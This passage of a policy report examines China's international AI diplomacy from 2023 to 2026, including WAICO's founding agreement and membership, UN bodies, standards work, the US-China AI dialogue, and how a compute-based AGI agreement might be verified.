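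Two weeks later a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. China signed the summit's declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, partly because of problems controlling them. They promised to work together to identify the risks, but the declaration did not oblige them to test or hold back any model.

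China's next proposal was about access. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on "capacity-building", which means helping countries with skills, infrastructure and training. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that China can use against export controls without naming them. The United States supported the resolution but kept its export controls, so it evidently did not consider its support a concession.

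China then gathered support for the resolution. China and Zambia set up a group of friendly states at the UN to work on capacity-building. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia, welcomed both the resolution and the group, according to GMT8 Press (2025).

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. In the plan's 13 points, the government proposed shared computing infrastructure, cross-border open-source communities and common technical standards. On safety, it wanted countries to sort risks into tiers, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The plan was more practical than the 2023 initiative, but it had no budget or deadlines. In the same speech, Li proposed what became WAICO (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025).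 He also complained about chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent.

Xi himself promoted the organisation at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea in November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) connects that appearance with a government white paper on global governance, published in June 2026. The founding members had signed the agreement by the time Xi spoke in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, so he could announce WAICO as an accomplishment. In that speech, he called for a just and equitable system of global AI governance and criticised countries for stretching national security to cover AI.

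Chinese legal researchers help promote these proposals abroad. A week after Xi's speech, a branch of the China Law Society, the official body for legal scholars, hosted Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing. China Daily's *China's AI governance plans hailed amid rising global regulatory challenges* (2026) reports that Wang Hongxiang, the society's executive vice-president, wanted China's legal framework to keep up with international rules as well as deal with problems at home. Because the article contains only praise for China's plans, it is better evidence of the society's purpose than of foreign lawyers' views.

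### What WAICO is supposed to do

WAICO's founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The most useful English summary of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

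A Council of the members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state may join. SESEC lists three priorities:

- training, joint research and policy exchanges, so that developing countries benefit from AI;
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and building open-source projects together;
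- supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

Governments that signed the agreement add a fourth task, aligning technical standards, which matters more for rule-making. A Russian government statement, reported in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026), lists greater consistency between technical standards among the organization's main functions. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists "harmonizing technical standards" and making systems work together. Kazakhstan's government expected common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, "exclusively" for civilian purposes, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026).

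Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants AI to read chest X-rays. WAICO could introduce the ministry to a Chinese supplier, train the radiographers and help agree on a format for the images. Zambia would get a service it might otherwise wait years for. But if the format suited only that supplier's software, the ministry would find it expensive to switch later. The same project can therefore both widen access and spread Chinese standards, and judging which effect was larger would require reading the contract.

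SESEC's summary includes no voting rule or scale of contributions, and it notes that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August. These details will largely determine how much control China has. If the Council decides by majority, the other members could outvote China. If it decides by consensus, China could block any decision but could not push through a standard that another member opposed. Formal votes would matter less if China paid for most of the programmes, since few governments vote against the country that funds their training centre.

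The agreement commits members, in general terms, to reduce risks and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. But in SESEC's account, no organ of WAICO tests models, investigates accidents or inspects developers, and AGI does not come up. The Council can set up working groups and could create one on loss of control, but that group would not include most of the governments it needed to talk to.

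### Who has joined, and is the agreement in force?

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish a global AI cooperation body on 16 July 2026. Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, although Vladimir Putin had backed the proposal in talks with Xi in February. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among them. By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

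| Region | Signatories by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
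| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

A Chinese research exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that these 37 states have nearly half of the world's land and people. China accounts for a large part of both. The list includes no EU members and omits the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. China is the only country on it with developers close to the frontier.

India's absence is the most awkward for an organisation that claims to serve developing countries. India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization but was also absent from an earlier declaration on AI by nine of the bloc's leaders, which Geopolitechs translates in *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. All nine leaders' countries have signed the WAICO agreement.

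Some WAICO members also have ties to other blocs. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the group of mostly richer democracies that SESEC treats as WAICO's counterpart. Serbia and Georgia have applied to join the EU and would have to adopt its AI Act if admitted. These governments probably see WAICO as an extra source of money and technology, and they have not promised to follow Chinese rules.

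A state that signs a treaty usually isn't bound by it until it also ratifies or accepts it. The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. It dealt with a water law and a law on Antarctica in the same closing meeting, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that China had been the first to ratify, as 第一财经 reported.

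Russia later accepted the agreement. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed the decree and that the foreign ministry would notify China. Other signatories may have done the same with less publicity.

The agreement was probably not in force by early December. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date it enters into force, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the writer most likely confused the two. A treaty with 38 signatories would normally need more than two or three ratifications to take effect, and on 9 November Guo was still talking about preparations for setting up WAICO.

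### The United Nations and the standards bodies

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025 with Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Neither body covers military AI or can give orders to developers.

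China had supported both bodies in its 2025 action plan. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. China has two of the 40 seats, the most any nationality may have. They are held by Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Two seats won't let China determine the panel's conclusions. Beijing gains more from the panel's existence, because a UN body gives it many sympathetic states and equal standing with Washington.

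In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel members defined a balanced analysis as one that assesses the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Such an analysis could help governments address the risk of losing control of AI, since governments that distrust each other's laboratories might accept a shared account of what tests have found. But the panel members depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

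China has been more active in technical standards. According to Global Times, China's State Administration for Market Regulation claims that the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses, including smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and models "poisoned" with deliberately corrupted training data.

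The number of standards is a weak measure of influence. One standard that every cloud company adopts matters more than 20 that nobody uses, and the regulator doesn't claim that all 78 are finished or widely used. International standards are also voluntary, and national bodies from many countries vote on them. The main international committee for AI standards has an American secretariat. Even so, a standard for factory robots can become compulsory in practice when buyers write it into their contracts, and China has more factories in which to test such standards than any other country.

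### The channel with the United States

Chinese and American officials had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not arrange a second round. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was valuable because it was simple, but neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

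After Xi's summit with President Trump in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the United States, both sides had agreed to that term. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, Reuters reported, and in its own statement the next day it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

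The two names differ less in meaning than they appear to, because the Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". The American title therefore doesn't commit anyone to discussing machines that surpass people. China may have kept the ordinary term because its officials have not accepted that superintelligence is near, or because it did not want to adopt an American president's slogan. An agenda under either name could cover loss of control.

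The next exchange was due by November, and it is not clear that it took place. On 2 December, Gong Ke urged the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident, which they would have to do before the channel could work properly. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, an official in Beijing would need to know whether to treat it as an incident to report, a crime for the police or an intelligence matter to keep quiet. Without a definition, each government will be tempted to report the other side's accidents and not its own.

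### Which aims fit the record?

Observers attribute at least four aims to China: helping developing countries, shaping the rules, escaping export controls and making AI safer. The texts China has signed, and those it has declined to sign, help show whether its conduct fits these aims.

| Text or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
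| American UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Chinese UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Proposed | Supported |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Statement on inclusive AI, Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | In favour | Against |
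| Declaration on military AI, Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Signed | Did not sign |

China most often says that it wants developing countries to have access to AI. A state media report by CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, and Xu (2025), a commentator for the same broadcaster, calls the proposal "a pivotal step". The best evidence for this aim lies outside diplomacy, in China's open-source models, which have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Global Times. Many of those will be repeat downloads by automated software, but a developer in Nairobi can still run a Chinese model without paying for it.

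Companies paid for those models, though, and the state's contribution is harder to see. China hosts WAICO in Shanghai, but SESEC's account includes no budget for its programmes. The export limits that China proposed in October are also hard to reconcile with its complaints about other countries' barriers. If China announced a large WAICO fund that members could spend on non-Chinese suppliers, that would be strong evidence that access is its first priority.

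There is more evidence that China wants to shape the rules. China proposed WAICO, hosts it, holds the treaty documents and was the first to ratify. Beijing already hosts the World Data Organization. SESEC compares the arrangement to the Belt and Road and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. The table also supports this reading, since its only treaty, WAICO, is one that China largely designed and was willing to be bound by. But the United States and the EU also try to spread their own rules, and a government can want influence and still offer its partners something useful.

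China's desire for relief from export controls explains some of the wording, including the 2023 complaint about supply chains and Li's remark about chips, but it explains WAICO less well. None of the listed members can make the most advanced AI chips, and the countries whose companies dominate the supply chain stayed out. Malaysia, which packages chips and hosts data centres, could give some practical help. Otherwise, China can expect very little hardware from WAICO, though it can expect sympathy and perhaps votes at the UN.

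China's record on safety is mixed. It signed at Bletchley, supported the UN panel and agreed to an incident channel with its main rival, which suggests that it thinks the danger is real. It also has a domestic network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, for joint work with foreign institutes. Yet it did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which was closer to Bletchley in subject than anything else in the table. It signed a text on military AI in The Hague in 2023 but has stayed out of two others since 2024. None of the safety texts it has signed requires Chinese developers to change what they do.

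These choices suggest that China cares most about having a strong position wherever rules are made. It accepts safety commitments that require little of it and is cautious about those that could limit its companies or its army. The same could be said of the United States, although it has recently rejected even some commitments that would require little of it.

### What would it take to verify an agreement on AGI?

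An agreement to limit or delay AGI would be worth little if each side suspected the other of cheating. No instrument can detect AGI, so the parties would first have to agree on something else to measure. The usual proposal is computing power. A modern AI chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in both California's law and China's export proposal, takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

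That many chips need a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity, and satellites can spot both. But a satellite can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions for a chatbot. Verification would therefore need several layers:

- each government declares its large data centres and stocks of advanced chips;
- inspectors, or tamper-proof devices on the chips, check what large clusters are computing;
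- independent testers examine the most capable models, including those that a company uses only internally;
- employees can report violations without punishment.

Each layer has weaknesses. Smuggled chips would be missing from the declarations, and a developer could split a training run between several smaller sites. The threshold would also have to fall as training methods improved, and inspectors could not recall a model whose weights were already public.

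China takes no position on such inspections in its main proposals. In 2023 it said developers should build AI that people could review, monitor and trace, but it did not offer foreigners access to Chinese laboratories. Its emphasis on sovereignty suggests it would be reluctant to allow inspections. Inspectors in a Chinese data centre might see how many restricted American chips it had, and would probably need access to records that Chinese law treats as secret. American companies would have similar objections to Chinese inspectors.

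China accepts inspections in other fields. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it lets international inspectors visit its chemical plants. But although it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it has never ratified it, and neither has the United States. China's record therefore doesn't rule out inspections of AI, but it gives no reason to expect them soon.

The same Global Times article approvingly quotes a *New York Times* commentary saying that America treats frontier models like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, a lower-risk technology to share and sell. The comparison is less comfortable for Beijing than the newspaper seems to think, because if it holds, there is a good case for inspecting frontier AI. Countries that buy civilian reactors generally have to accept international inspections, in case someone diverts the material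 to make a bomb.

China and the United States could start smaller, by telling each other about planned training runs above 10^26 operations. Chinese officials would need to find out anyway which companies had exceeded that threshold, to enforce the draft export rule. Neither government could fully trust the other's list, but each could ask about a huge data centre that showed up in satellite pictures and was missing from the list.
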